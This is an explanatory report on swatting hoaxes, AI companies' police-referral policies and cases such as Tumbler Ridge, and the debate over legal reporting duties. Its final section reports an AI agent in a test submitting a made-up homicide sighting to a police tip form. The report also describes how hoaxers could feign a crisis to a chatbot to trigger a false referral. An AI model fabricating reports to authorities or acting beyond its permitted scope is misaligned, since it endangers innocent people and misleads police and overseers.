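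Swatting would be a small share of all 911 calls even on a high estimate. Americans call 911 about 240 million times a year, so if the national total of swatting calls were ten times the survey's minimum, they would make up about one call in 13,000. Hoaxes must be a much larger share of calls about shootings and hostages, but nobody has published that figure.

Records of swatting are poor. Of the survey respondents, 277 said that no central or outside body tracks their centre's swatting data. Most (598) report incidents to local investigators, but only 152 notify the FBI and 99 a state homeland security office. Centres also log hoaxes under different headings, including "false alarm", which mixes them with accidental false alarms. Hoax calls from one person to five counties in one night may therefore look like five unrelated incidents. The survey found that 445 respondents wanted a national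 database.

The alliance also found that many centres have no written procedure for a suspected hoax, though it does not give a number. Call-takers with swatting training reported more confidence in spotting hoaxes. That is a reason to study the training, but the survey did not test whether anyone could tell a hoax from a real call, so confident staff could still be wrong.

### Homes, schools and public officials

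Private homes are the most frequent target, according to the alliance. In August 2026, the FBI warned that hoax calls were shifting from private individuals towards schools, government buildings, places of worship, transport hubs and hospitals. Homes can remain the largest group even as calls aimed at institutions become more common. The alliance's report cites more than 850 verified swatting calls to American schools in the 2023–24 school year and more than 50 incidents aimed at members of Congress around the 2024 election.

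In late August 2025, callers falsely reported gunmen at American universities as students arrived for the new term. Analysts at two research organisations judged that an online group called Purgatory was very likely responsible for the hoaxes at ten of them. WHYY's *'Purgatory is on the roll again'* reported that federal prosecutors had already charged some of the group's members over earlier hoaxes.

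Call-takers can detect hoaxes about universities more easily than hoaxes about homes. A gunman on a busy campus would normally prompt dozens of calls, so a single report is suspicious if no others follow within minutes, and the university's own security staff can check. A murder inside a house may have only one surviving witness, so a lone call is weak evidence of a hoax, and there may be no one else to ask. The danger to each person is probably also greater at a house, where officers who expect a killer meet one frightened household.

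### What a hoax does at the address

The best-known death followed a quarrel between two players of the video game *Call of Duty*. Casey Viner, in Ohio, asked Tyler Barriss, in Los Angeles, to swat Shane Gaskill, in Wichita, Kansas. Gaskill noticed that Barriss was following him online and dared him to do it, but gave an address where he no longer lived. Barriss made the call on 28 December 2017. According to the Justice Department's *California Man Sentenced In Deadly Wichita Swatting Case*, officers surrounded the house believing that a man inside had killed his father and was holding relatives hostage.

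Andrew Finch, 28, lived there and knew none of the three. He stepped onto the porch, and police told him to put up his hands. When he unexpectedly lowered them, an officer shot and killed him. Because of the call, the officers had reason to mistake a confused man for a murderer about to reach for a gun.

Barriss had also made dozens of hoax calls in which nobody was hurt. Deaths seem to be rare, and WHYY refers to "a handful". If five people had died in 10,000 hoaxes, the risk would be one death in 2,000. The numbers of deaths and hoaxes are guesses to give an idea of scale, but few other kinds of false report carry nearly as high a risk of death to the victim.

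A police response to a hoax call can cause a death even if no officer fires a shot. In 2020, a group of harassers wanted 60-year-old Mark Herring's Twitter name, @Tennessee. Krebs on Security (2021), a cybercrime news site, reported that they first sent him messages and food deliveries that had not been paid for. Shane Sonderman, a member of the group, then posted Herring's address in a chat room, and a minor in the United Kingdom made the hoax call. Officers told Herring to come to the street with his hands up. He could not open the lock on his back fence and said he could not climb over it, so he crawled under. When he stood up, he collapsed with a heart attack, and he died soon afterwards in hospital.

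Driving to a hoax call is also dangerous. The federal indictment in *United States of America v. Thomasz Szabo*, filed in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes a false report of a murder and kidnapping at a former police official's home in December 2023. A car accident during the response caused serious injuries. The indictment also lists reports about targets' former homes and about houses next door to them. As in Wichita, police could arrive at the home of someone the hoaxer had never heard of. An AI company that works out a user's address from old account details could also send police to the wrong home, even without a hoaxer.

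Most victims are not physically injured, but the experience can still be terrifying. Alan Filion, a teenager from Lancaster, California, made more than 375 swatting and threat calls between August 2022 and January 2024, about five a week. In some cases, officers entered homes with guns drawn and detained the people inside, according to the Justice Department's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree*. Filion boasted online that police usually handcuffed the families and searched their houses for bodies. The calls also kept officers and dispatchers from other emergencies, although the court records do not include a count of the resulting delays.

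### How long callers go uncaught

Court records show how long some repeat offenders carried on, but not how often police identify a hoaxer, because nobody can prosecute an unknown caller. Filion was active for about 17 months. Sonderman's conspiracy ran from at least July 2018 to May 2020, according to the Justice Department's *Serial Swatter Sentenced to Sixty Months in Federal Custody*. Kunzelman (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Romanian man sentenced to prison for swatting spree*, that Thomasz Szabo, a Romanian who led an online swatting ring, had turned to hoax calls by late 2020 and that Romanian authorities did not search his home until January 2024.

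| Defendant | Conduct | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Tyler Barriss | Made the fatal Wichita call and dozens of other hoaxes | 20 years |
| Casey Viner | Asked for the Wichita call | 15 months |
| Shane Sonderman | Took part in the campaign that led to Herring's death | 5 years |
| Alan Filion | Made more than 375 calls, some for pay | 4 years |
| Thomasz Szabo | Led a ring that targeted more than 75 officials | 4 years |
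| Ashton Garcia | Swatted and extorted victims in two countries | 3 years |

The Justice Department reported Viner's sentence in *Ohio Gamer Sentenced In Deadly Swatting Case* and Garcia's in *Bremerton Washington, man sentenced to 3 years in prison*. The sentences correspond more closely to deaths and the limits of the available charges than to the number of calls. Filion made too many calls for prosecutors to charge them all, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Filion* (2025). Someone considering a hoax call could reasonably expect to stay free for months or years and then, if nobody died, to spend a few years in prison.

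Keven Hendricks, a New Jersey police officer who has investigated these cases and been a victim of one, thinks police are partly responsible for the low risk of arrest. He told a police conference that departments often dismiss hoaxes as a nuisance when the caller is in another jurisdiction or the technology is unfamiliar. *Swatting and False Emergency Calls*, Baker's article for the police training company Lexipol, reports Hendricks's view that swatters often make mistakes that lead investigators to them. The convictions give this view some support, but they provide no evidence about callers who made no mistakes.

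A few people make many of the hoax calls. One teenager's calls in a year equaled about 15% of the survey's minimum national estimate. An AI tool that let each prolific hoaxer make twice as many reports could therefore raise the total sharply, even if no one new took up swatting. For the same reason, catching one person can prevent hundreds of hoaxes.

### Warning signs and synthetic voices

The FBI's August 2026 list of warning signs overlaps with CISA's poster for call-takers, but adds that callers may sound too calm for what they describe, mispronounce local street or city names, or be calling from abroad. The FBI advises considering the signs together and in context.

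The arithmetic supports that advice. Suppose that one call in 13,000 is a hoax and that a sign appears in 90% of hoaxes and 1% of genuine calls. For every hoax that shows the sign, about 144 genuine calls will show it too. A call-taker who refused help because of one sign would nearly always be refusing a genuine caller. Several independent signs in a call about a mass shooting are far stronger evidence of a hoax, and the call-taker can then warn the officers while still sending them.

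The survey recorded 262 reports of AI-generated voices in swatting calls, equivalent to about a third of respondents if each report came from a different one. The count relies on what call-takers heard, so it may include older text-to-speech software or a person reading flatly from a script. It will also miss the best imitations, because people often fail to recognise a good synthetic voice. The figure is therefore better evidence that call-takers are encountering such voices than of how often they do.

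Synthetic voices were already effective when they were much cruder. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 524* describes Torswats, a seller of hoax calls who posted recordings of calls made in computer-generated voices in early 2023. Some prompted school lockdowns, searches or armed responses. Journalists later identified Torswats as Filion. Call-takers had instructions to treat every report as real, so a hoaxer's voice mainly had to conceal who was speaking and did not have to be very convincing. Better voices may therefore increase the success of hoaxes less than one might expect, though they would remove one of the clues call-takers now rely on.

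Emergency call centres might treat any synthetic voice as a sign of a hoax. That would catch some swatters, but it would also flag honest calls from AI agents and from people with speech impairments who talk through a device.

Hoaxers can also fake the evidence a cautious responder might ask for. In October 2025, a woman in St. Petersburg, Florida, reported that a man had broken into her home and sexually battered her, and supplied a picture of him that she had made with ChatGPT. Officers, rescue personnel and a detective responded, and investigators collected DNA samples. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1479* (2026) says that police found the image in a deleted folder, dated before the alleged attack. The date exposed the lie, but only after the response. She pleaded no contest to a false-report charge. A photograph from a caller is therefore weak confirmation unless it comes from a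 camera the caller does not control.

### When a crisis line relays the hoax

Some hoaxers, instead of calling emergency services themselves, tell a false story to a suicide or domestic violence hotline, whose staff then contact police in good faith. Baker calls this "swatting by proxy". It is the closest precedent for deceiving an AI company into summoning responders, because in both cases the organisation that makes the report believes it.

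Prosecutors allege in the Szabo indictment that between 12 and 23 December 2023, his co-defendant Nemanja Radovanovic sent six text messages to a crisis hotline, falsely reporting murders, a violent crime and imminent suicides at the homes of Szabo's chosen targets or their relatives. In one, he allegedly threatened to kill a child hostage and any officers who came. When Szabo learned of the last message, he congratulated Radovanovic and told him to swat the victim's spouse the next day. Szabo has pleaded guilty. Kunzelman reported in April 2026 that the case against Radovanovic was unresolved.

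Hotline staff reading a text message can't hear the sender's voice or any background noise. A counsellor also has less reason than a police call-taker to suspect a lie. The job depends on believing people in distress, and challenging a suicidal person's story could harm them.

The ring later switched to calling government agencies directly. The indictment lists about 110 false reports between 12 December and 9 January, of which only seven went through a crisis line. From Christmas Eve onwards, nearly all were direct phone calls to agencies. The indictment does not explain the change. The hotline may have been slower or less reliable at producing a police response, or direct calls may have worked so well that the ring did not need an intermediary.

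The seventh hotline report shows that police can still stop a hoax after dispatching officers. On Christmas Day, a caller told a suicide hotline that he had shot his girlfriend and was about to kill himself, and gave the address of Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a member of Congress. The hotline transferred the call to police. The Washington Times (2024) cited reports that the department dispatched officers, established that there was no threat and cancelled the response before the officers arrived. Police might find it harder to check on a target who is not a public figure.

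The Justice Department's *Riverside Man Charged in Indictment Alleging Pattern of 'Swatting' Calls Threatening Schools* describes another case, in which prosecutors say a man made more than a dozen calls in early 2023 while impersonating his victim. He allegedly first called a suicide prevention centre and a veterans' crisis line, claiming to be considering suicide or killing others, and then threatened seven schools and an airport. Police responded and determined that the calls were fake. These are only allegations, but the method would transfer easily to a chatbot, where a user's own words about suicide or violence trigger a review.

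Sonderman's group made other false reports before it turned to swatting, which it used if the target still refused to hand over an account. Krebs on Security reported that victims told prosecutors the harassers had falsely reported child abuse to social services and made false reports to suicide hotlines in the victims' names. Requesting a welfare check can serve the same purpose as swatting for someone who mainly wants to frighten a person or leave a record against them.

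Nobody seems to have measured how many requests for welfare checks are malicious. Child protection offers a rough comparison, because it also relies on reports from strangers and relatives. In a 2005 study of Canadian investigations from 1998, Nico Trocmé and Nicholas Bala found that caseworkers considered the allegations intentionally false in 4% of cases, and in 12% of cases where the family had a custody or access dispute. More than a third of all investigations were unsubstantiated, so honest mistakes and unprovable suspicions far outnumbered lies. Caseworkers can misjudge intent, but the study suggests that malicious reports come disproportionately from people with a personal conflict, whom a count of online swatting groups would miss.

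### Feigning a crisis to a chatbot

The same deception could work on an AI company. Someone could pose as the victim in a chat and write as though they were about to kill somebody. If the company's software flagged the conversation and its reviewers believed it, the company would make the false report. Al-Sibai raised this possibility in 2025 in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, after OpenAI disclosed that it might refer users to law enforcement if they planned to harm others. Al-Sibai asked OpenAI how it would prevent such abuse and had received no answer by publication.

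No case of this kind appears to be on the public record, but police do act on what people type to chatbots. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) described a Florida woman who faced a felony charge after Anthropic reported her conversation with its chatbot, Claude. In December 2026, Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* reported that South Korean police had visited a man who threatened Anthropic's headquarters in a chat. Anthropic had passed his messages and data to the FBI, and police found no dangerous materials. Neither account suggests that someone impersonated the user, but the Korean case shows that a typed threat can lead to a police visit in another country.

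The lack of a documented case is only weak reassurance, because companies have been making these referrals for only a short time. Hoaxes could also go unrecognized. A victim might never learn that the report to police began with a chatbot, and officers who found a calm, puzzled person might record a welfare check with nothing wrong. A successful hoax would then look the same in the files as an honest mistake by the company.

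A hoax would be more credible to police if an AI company reported it. CISA's questions for suspicious calls test whether the caller is honest, and a company reviewer can answer them truthfully and give a real callback number. Knowing that a trained reviewer has read the conversation may further reassure police, although the reviewer has seen only the text that the hoaxer wrote.

The call-taker would also be speaking to a reviewer instead of the hoaxer. If the call-taker repeated a question to see whether the story changed, the reviewer would read out the same transcript both times. Nobody on the call could describe the house or say who was inside.

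Many swatters probably would not bother trying to get a chatbot company to refer a false story to police. In Szabo's case, prosecutors wrote that swatting appealed to him and his followers because it "often resulted in an observable real-world impact", and the ring streamed some attacks live to an online audience. With a chatbot referral, the hoaxer could not plan to watch or stream the response, because they wouldn't know whether a reviewer had believed the story or when police might arrive. The company also keeps the conversation and details of the connection and account, which may give investigators more evidence than an anonymous phone call does. The method would better suit a stalker or an embittered former partner, who may not care which day the police come.

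A few faked crises would hardly change a company's error rate. Suppose it refers 1,000 users a year to emergency responders and 100 of them pose a real danger, a positive predictive value of 10%. Twenty successful hoaxes would lower that to 9.8%. Those 20 could still lead to the most dangerous visits of the year, because the hoaxers would have written them to provoke the strongest possible response. A company that tracked only its overall accuracy would miss these hoaxes, so it would need to count suspected impersonation separately.

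One defence is for the company to verify who is typing. It could at least tell police which details come from the user's account and which the user typed into the chat, because a name and address that appear only in the conversation are no more reliable than an anonymous caller's word. Even a matching account does not prove who is typing. Sonderman's group took control of one victim's phone number, and in a separate Justice Department case, hoaxers broke into people's doorbell cameras and used one of them to taunt the officers who came. A message from the victim's account, or a reassuring answer on the victim's number, could therefore come from the attacker.

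## Company records of chatbot users reported to police

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published a fairly detailed account of how it decides whether to refer a user to police. Its staff decide by reading the user's written conversations, and the user is sometimes in another country. People outside the company usually learn of a case only if police, lawyers or reporters make it public.

### From a flagged message to a police report

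According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the process starts with automated systems that analyse what users write and how they use their accounts. Some are classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as threats of violence, while others look for blocked terms or copies of known files. Because a single message can seem harmless, OpenAI has also trained ChatGPT to detect warning signs that build up over a long conversation or across several.

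When the software flags a conversation, a trained reviewer reads it along with the surrounding messages and any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case to investigators, who assess the overall risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the investigators find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies police. OpenAI's description does not include the criteria or specify whether police receive the whole conversation, an excerpt or a summary.

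The published process has no step in which staff speak to the user, so a reviewer has to infer from the transcript what a call-taker would find out by asking. Users can appeal a ban and regain their account if they succeed, but an appeal would come too late to stop a police visit.

Human reviewers dismiss many false positives, but they can't catch cases the software misses, because they see only what it flags. Even careful reviewers will make some mistakes when the software monitors so many people. If it monitored 500 million users and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of them, reviewers would receive 50,000 harmless conversations. Reviewers who correctly dismissed 99.6% of those would still report 200 harmless people to police.

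### Threats to other people and to oneself

OpenAI first described its rule on police referrals in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). Reviewers who found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others might refer the case to police. The company was "currently not referring self-harm cases", out of respect for users' privacy. It has since revised the part of the rule on threats to others.

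| Date | Threats to others | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | May refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm | No referrals "currently" |
| February 2026 | Can refer even if the user never discusses a target, means or timing | Directs users to local support |
| April 2026 | Notifies police of an imminent and credible risk | Directs users to crisis resources and, in the most serious cases, emergency help |

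The main change is that reviewers need less detail to report a user. Under the older approach, vague talk of violence might not be reported because the user had not described a plan. The later criteria account for dangerous people who don't tell a chatbot their plans. This should catch more real threats, but it also brings in more people who are angry, ill or writing fiction, since they also tend not to mention a target or date.

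The current rule on self-harm is less clear. The April 2026 policy names only harm to others as a reason to notify police, and it neither repeats nor withdraws the August 2025 statement. OpenAI probably still does not refer adults to police if they write only about hurting themselves. Teenagers may be an exception. The news article *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* reports that OpenAI said it could notify parents, and potentially police, if a teenager's conversations showed signs of self-harm.

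Changing this rule could matter more than changing the rule on violence in any way, because so many people talk to ChatGPT about suicide. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) gives an estimate, based on OpenAI's data, of more than a million users a week. If the company referred one in 1,000 of them each week, it would send police about 13,000 reports a quarter.

Anthropic also combines automated detection with human review. According to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private* (2026), it generally gives user information to authorities only in response to valid legal process, such as a court order. It makes an exception if it believes that there is an emergency involving imminent physical harm or death and that prompt disclosure may help avert it. As summarised, the exception could cover a suicidal user, because it is not limited to harm to others.

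Google's general policy on government requests is more specific. It allows the company to give an agency information if it reasonably believes this could prevent a death or serious physical harm, and it lists school shootings and suicide prevention as possible cases. Google wrote the policy for its services as a whole, not specifically for its Gemini chatbot. A suicidal person's chance of a police visit might therefore depend on which chatbot they confided in, and few users are likely to know that.

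### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who would kill eight people in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Human reviewers considered whether to ban the account and tell police. OpenAI banned it but did not tell police.

Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister that month. She wrote that, based on what the company could see in June 2025, it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold, but that it would refer the same account under its revised criteria.

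The letter dates the work on those criteria to "several months ago", so OpenAI had probably begun to relax its rule before the shooting. There is no sign that it then reviewed the accounts it had already banned. A company that lowers its escalation threshold could recheck old cases against the new one with fairly little work, since reviewers have already read them once.

The ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company discovered a second account only after the shooter's name became public. O'Leary promised better detection of repeat offenders, periodic checks of the thresholds in the automated systems, and direct contacts with Canadian police so that referrals would reach them quickly.

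British Columbia sued OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco in September 2026. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that the province alleges the company's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and its leadership refused. No court has tested this allegation. If it is true, detection and review both worked, and better detection would not have helped. The failure would lie in the threshold for reporting to police, or in managers' power to overrule the reviewers who had read the conversation.

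The conversations would help settle the matter, but OpenAI has refused to give them to the province. Wilkins wrote that the shooter had relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the attack, whereas Weichel reported in September that the details of the conversations had never been made public. Outsiders therefore can't judge how alarming the messages looked in June 2025, before the attack.

This is the clearest known example of a missed case by a chatbot company, though the term fits awkwardly. The attack came about eight months after OpenAI banned the account, so even a reviewer who knew the date would have struggled to call it "imminent", the word OpenAI's current policy still uses. Since OpenAI says it would now refer the account to police, its reviewers must be either reading "imminent" loosely or treating signs that a person is dangerous as enough, without evidence of an attack in the coming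 days.

The province argues in its filing that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". It might have, depending on what officers found at the door and what the law let them do about it. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of related claims by victims and families, arguing that courts in British Columbia should hear them, partly because the shooting involves local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. The company has an obvious interest in pointing to other institutions, but a referral in June 2025, eight months before the shooting, would have been only one of several chances to intervene.

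### Over 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) noted that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say which countries' authorities received the reports, how many concerned specific victims, or how many led to arrests. OpenAI also did not say how many users or conversations the referrals came from. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) noted that the announcement did not say how many accounts OpenAI had banned.

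With 500 million users, 200 referrals in a quarter would be one for every 2.5 million people, so police are visiting a tiny share of ChatGPT's users because of what they typed. But the referral rate doesn't measure accuracy. The 200 could include a hundred people on the verge of violence or only two, and OpenAI could have missed many others in either case.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page mostly covers requests that authorities send to the company. It lists 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. In the previous six months, OpenAI received ten and disclosed data in response to one. The page doesn't give the number of referrals to police that OpenAI initiates, which is evidently much larger. It does give an exact count of the company's reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material, 126,597 in six months, so OpenAI can clearly keep and publish such records.

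The company has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, with updates every six months. It has committed to publish "relevant data" and anonymised examples, but not any particular measure. The most useful measures would be the number of referrals in which police found a weapon, a named target or other preparations, and the number in which they found nothing.

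OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation if the user seems fixated on violence, and that it may temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly. These steps are milder than calling police, and a mistaken one does the user little harm. They may also push a dangerous person towards another chatbot, whose maker would not have seen the earlier warning signs.

### A father in Brazil

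OpenAI wrote that its referrals were helping to disrupt "violent plots" and linked to two news reports as examples, one about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida, and the other about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo.

The man exchanged messages with ChatGPT for about two months, according to *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026). State police say the messages pointed to a possible plan to kill his eight-year-old son, carry out attacks and then kill himself. BBC Mundo's *Le dijo a ChatGPT que quería matar a su hijo* quotes some of the messages. In one, he wrote that he had offered someone 50,000 to kill him and his son, but the person refused because the son was a child. In another, he wrote that he wanted to know where his desire to kill people came from. Police believe he also discussed attacks on schools, churches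 and officers.

According to Rijo, who relied on a news site that cited the BBC, OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. Brazilian authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order not to approach his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

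The missing replies could change how the messages read. A man who asks where his violent urges come from may be looking for help, and the chatbot's answer might show whether the conversation turned to treatment or to methods of violence. If ChatGPT had asked him questions, some of his most alarming statements might be answers to them. Experts Diniz interviewed also stressed the need to examine the complete conversation before treating it as evidence of a crime.

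His release does not clear him, since Demirel (2026), in *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi*, attributes it to delays in the investigation. The order to keep away from his son also suggests that the authorities still saw a risk. The referral may have saved his son's life if he had really tried to hire a killer, but 54 days in custody is a serious harm if he was only describing thoughts that frightened him.

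The case OpenAI cites probably isn't one of the 200 referrals it counted for the quarter. The man left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so he must have entered it around 20 June, and the referral apparently came before the quarter began. The case may still be a fair example.

### A diary in Florida

The arrest report in the Florida case, as described by Tech Times UK, gives a much shorter timeline. On 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman told Claude that she intended to "shoot up" the sheriff's office. Early the next morning, she mentioned getting a new gun and called the situation a "last chance". Anthropic's software flagged the messages, human reviewers read them, and the company reported her. Deputies went to her home in Bonita Springs and detained her without incident.

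According to the sheriff, she told investigators she used AI like a "diary". That is a plausible reason to write such things with no plan to act on them, and people have long written worse in paper diaries that nobody read. But someone who did have a plan might also say this after an arrest. Anthropic has not publicly confirmed how it handled her conversation.

On the reported facts, the referral was reasonable. The messages named a target and a weapon and suggested that time was short, which is more detail than OpenAI's revised criteria require. A reviewer could not know whether the gun existed. A reasonable referral does not establish that she was dangerous, and the prosecution may not establish it either, because the charge is making a written threat of violence and prosecutors can win a conviction without proving that she would have carried it out.

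The press has reported few of these cases. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) links to an article from the technology site Tom's Hardware that counted the Florida woman's as at least the third such conversation to reach police since August. OpenAI alone made over 200 referrals in the quarter that ended four days after her first message. Most of the people involved are unknown to the public, including any whom police visited, found harmless and left alone.

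### Why a referral is hard to score

The public facts do not establish whether the Brazilian and Florida referrals were true or false positives. When a watch calls 911 from a ski slope, the crew finds either an injured skier or nobody who needs help. A threat, however, concerns something that has not happened yet, and the police visit may prevent it. If the person never attacks anyone, the record does not show whether the referral prevented a crime or was unnecessary.

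Police could reduce, but not remove, the doubt about whether a report was a false alarm by telling the company what they found. Evidence of a gun, a purchase, a journey to the target or a message to an accomplice would make it much more likely that the threat was real. If a thorough search found none of these, a false alarm would be more likely. Reviewers need this feedback to learn which of their decisions were right, but OpenAI has not said whether it collects it.

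To find missed cases, a company could compare the names of people who commit serious violence with its list of banned or flagged users and count how many it had decided not to report. OpenAI did something like this after Tumbler Ridge, when it used the shooter's name to find the second account. Regular searches would also show how many flagged users went on to harm nobody. A company needs that number to decide whether to lower its threshold for reporting, because one missed case among a million harmless flags calls for a different rule than one missed case among a hundred.

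### Telling a friend before telling police

OpenAI also lets adult users choose one adult whom the company may alert if the user seems to be at risk of self-harm. It began to roll out this feature, Trusted Contact, in May 2026, and *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains the steps. The chosen person must accept an invitation within a week. If software later detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, and if they agree that the concern is serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message by email, by text or in the app.

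The contact receives a message that self-harm came up in a worrying way, with a request to check in, but sees no part of the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour, which may be quick enough for someone whose despair deepens over an evening but not for someone who has already taken an overdose.

A false alarm here usually leads to no more than an awkward phone call, and the user has agreed to that risk in advance. Unlike a reviewer, a friend can ring the user, knock on the door or recognise a dark joke. If the danger is real, the friend can call 911, give a name and probably an address, and answer at least some of the call-taker's questions. If someone impersonated the user to stage a crisis, the friend would also hear about it first and might well spot the deception.

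This feature works only for people who have set it up. When an NPR reporter looked into it in September 2026, neither the reporter nor the reporter's editor had seen ChatGPT mention it, and a colleague who created a new account received no prompt to set it up. When asked about the feature by voice, ChatGPT first suggested that it might belong to another app, then corrected itself when pressed. OpenAI told NPR that the feature was not yet available by voice and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts. The company described adoption as good but gave no figures.

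The timing of that suggestion is a weakness. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to every user before an emergency. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside found the steps simple but thought someone very upset might find them harder to follow. In her organisation's focus groups, people with experience of suicidal thoughts wanted to make this kind of arrangement in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, warned that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, so those who have never confided in anyone may be reluctant to name a contact.

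Asking people to nominate a contact when they open an account would cost OpenAI little and would probably increase enrolment. It would not help people who have nobody to nominate or whose contact has become the source of the danger, such as an abusive partner. Users can remove a contact at any time, but a frightened person may not remember to do so.

### Whether the law should require reports

Current American law generally allows, but does not require, online services to disclose messages in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. After Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia's premier called for national rules on when AI companies must contact police, and Canada's justice minister said the government would step in if OpenAI did not make changes.

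One argument for a legal duty to report is that companies now set the threshold themselves. A company bears little of the harm when a user attacks strangers, but it may lose customers if it becomes known for reporting them. A statute would give every company the same rule, so none could gain by being more permissive. It could also protect reviewers whose managers want to overrule them, as British Columbia alleges happened at OpenAI.

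Therapists offer a precedent. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The therapist in that case had told campus police, but they detained the patient only briefly and let him go because he seemed rational. The patient killed Tatiana Tarasoff about two months later.

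In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Canadian law professor Michael Geist opposes requiring chatbot companies to report users to police. He accepts that, in hindsight, a report would have been better than a ban. But he argues that forcing companies to report what people write in private would encourage more surveillance and expose some users to police investigations "or worse". The same standard would presumably extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online. Geist distinguishes rules about what a chatbot may tell people from rules that make the company monitor what people tell the chatbot.

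Geist's objection to surveillance is strong against a duty to search for threats, but weaker against a duty to report a danger that a trained reviewer has already recognised, because OpenAI and Anthropic read flagged conversations anyway. However, this narrower duty would give companies a reason to review fewer conversations, since they could not be liable for what their staff never read. Lawmakers would have to set a minimum level of review, which would bring back much of the surveillance.

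Penalties could also distort a company's decision about whether to report a user. If a company were penalized heavily for every missed attack but not for needless police visits, its lawyers would tell it to report nearly everything. A law could reduce that pressure by protecting companies that follow a reasonable process, even if the outcome is bad. Geist similarly thinks people should judge OpenAI by its process and whether it followed that process.

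A reporting duty may also make people stop talking. In a 2014 study comparing American states, the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that mandatory duty-to-warn laws for therapists had increased homicides by 5%. Patients may hide violent thoughts if they know that the therapist must report them, and therapists may avoid dangerous patients. States differ in other ways that affect homicide, so the estimate is not conclusive, but it does show that a duty to report could cause more deaths than it prevents.

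Geist would instead start by requiring companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and report each year how many disclosures they make to authorities. If their thresholds then looked too high, the government could develop uniform ones. OpenAI's policy posts and planned report would provide some of this information, but the company chooses what to include, and Canada could not have learned from a total of "over 200" whether it included another account like the one in the Tumbler Ridge case.

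Another proposal is to separate crisis support from police reporting. A company would promise that talking about suicide leads only to crisis lines, counsellors or a trusted contact, and would contact police only about threats to other people. This could keep suicidal people talking and would spare them the risks of a welfare check by armed police. OpenAI's 2025 rule comes close to this, but the company said only that it was "currently" not referring self-harm cases to police, which is weak assurance for someone deciding whether to confide in a chatbot.

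The separation fails when one conversation contains both a suicide risk and a threat to someone else. The Brazilian farmer allegedly wrote about killing his son and himself, and a service limited to crisis support would have had to ignore the danger to the child. A workable promise would need an exception for threats to others, and users would have to know about it before they start typing. The company would also need a plan for a user who has already taken pills and has not named a contact. An ambulance could help that person without police involvement if the company knew where to send it.

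## Incidents and tests of AI agents contacting authorities

At OpenAI and Anthropic, employees read a flagged conversation before the company contacts police. An AI agent with a web browser or an email account can contact police without that review. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent police a tip describing an invented sighting in a real murder case.

### The Philadelphia murder tip

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in and submitted the tip form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a site Philadelphia police set up to gather tips about open homicide cases, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model, one of its smaller ones, made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carried them out.

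In the tip, the model claimed to have seen "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The website gave no description of a suspect, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out. The model also asked police to get in touch if the information was relevant, but left the name and contact fields empty.

Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or sign in to accounts, give out personal data or "submit anything destructive". However, Anthropic acknowledged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Software could recognise and block most of the forbidden actions, but to judge whether a submission is "destructive", the model has to work out what it will do to whoever receives it. A few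 sentences typed into a public form don't delete or break anything, so a literal reader could conclude that the rule allowed them.

A ban on submitting any form would have closed the gap, but it would also have ruled out many of the tasks Anthropic wanted to test. A ban on only police, court and emergency service forms would have ruled out far fewer of them.

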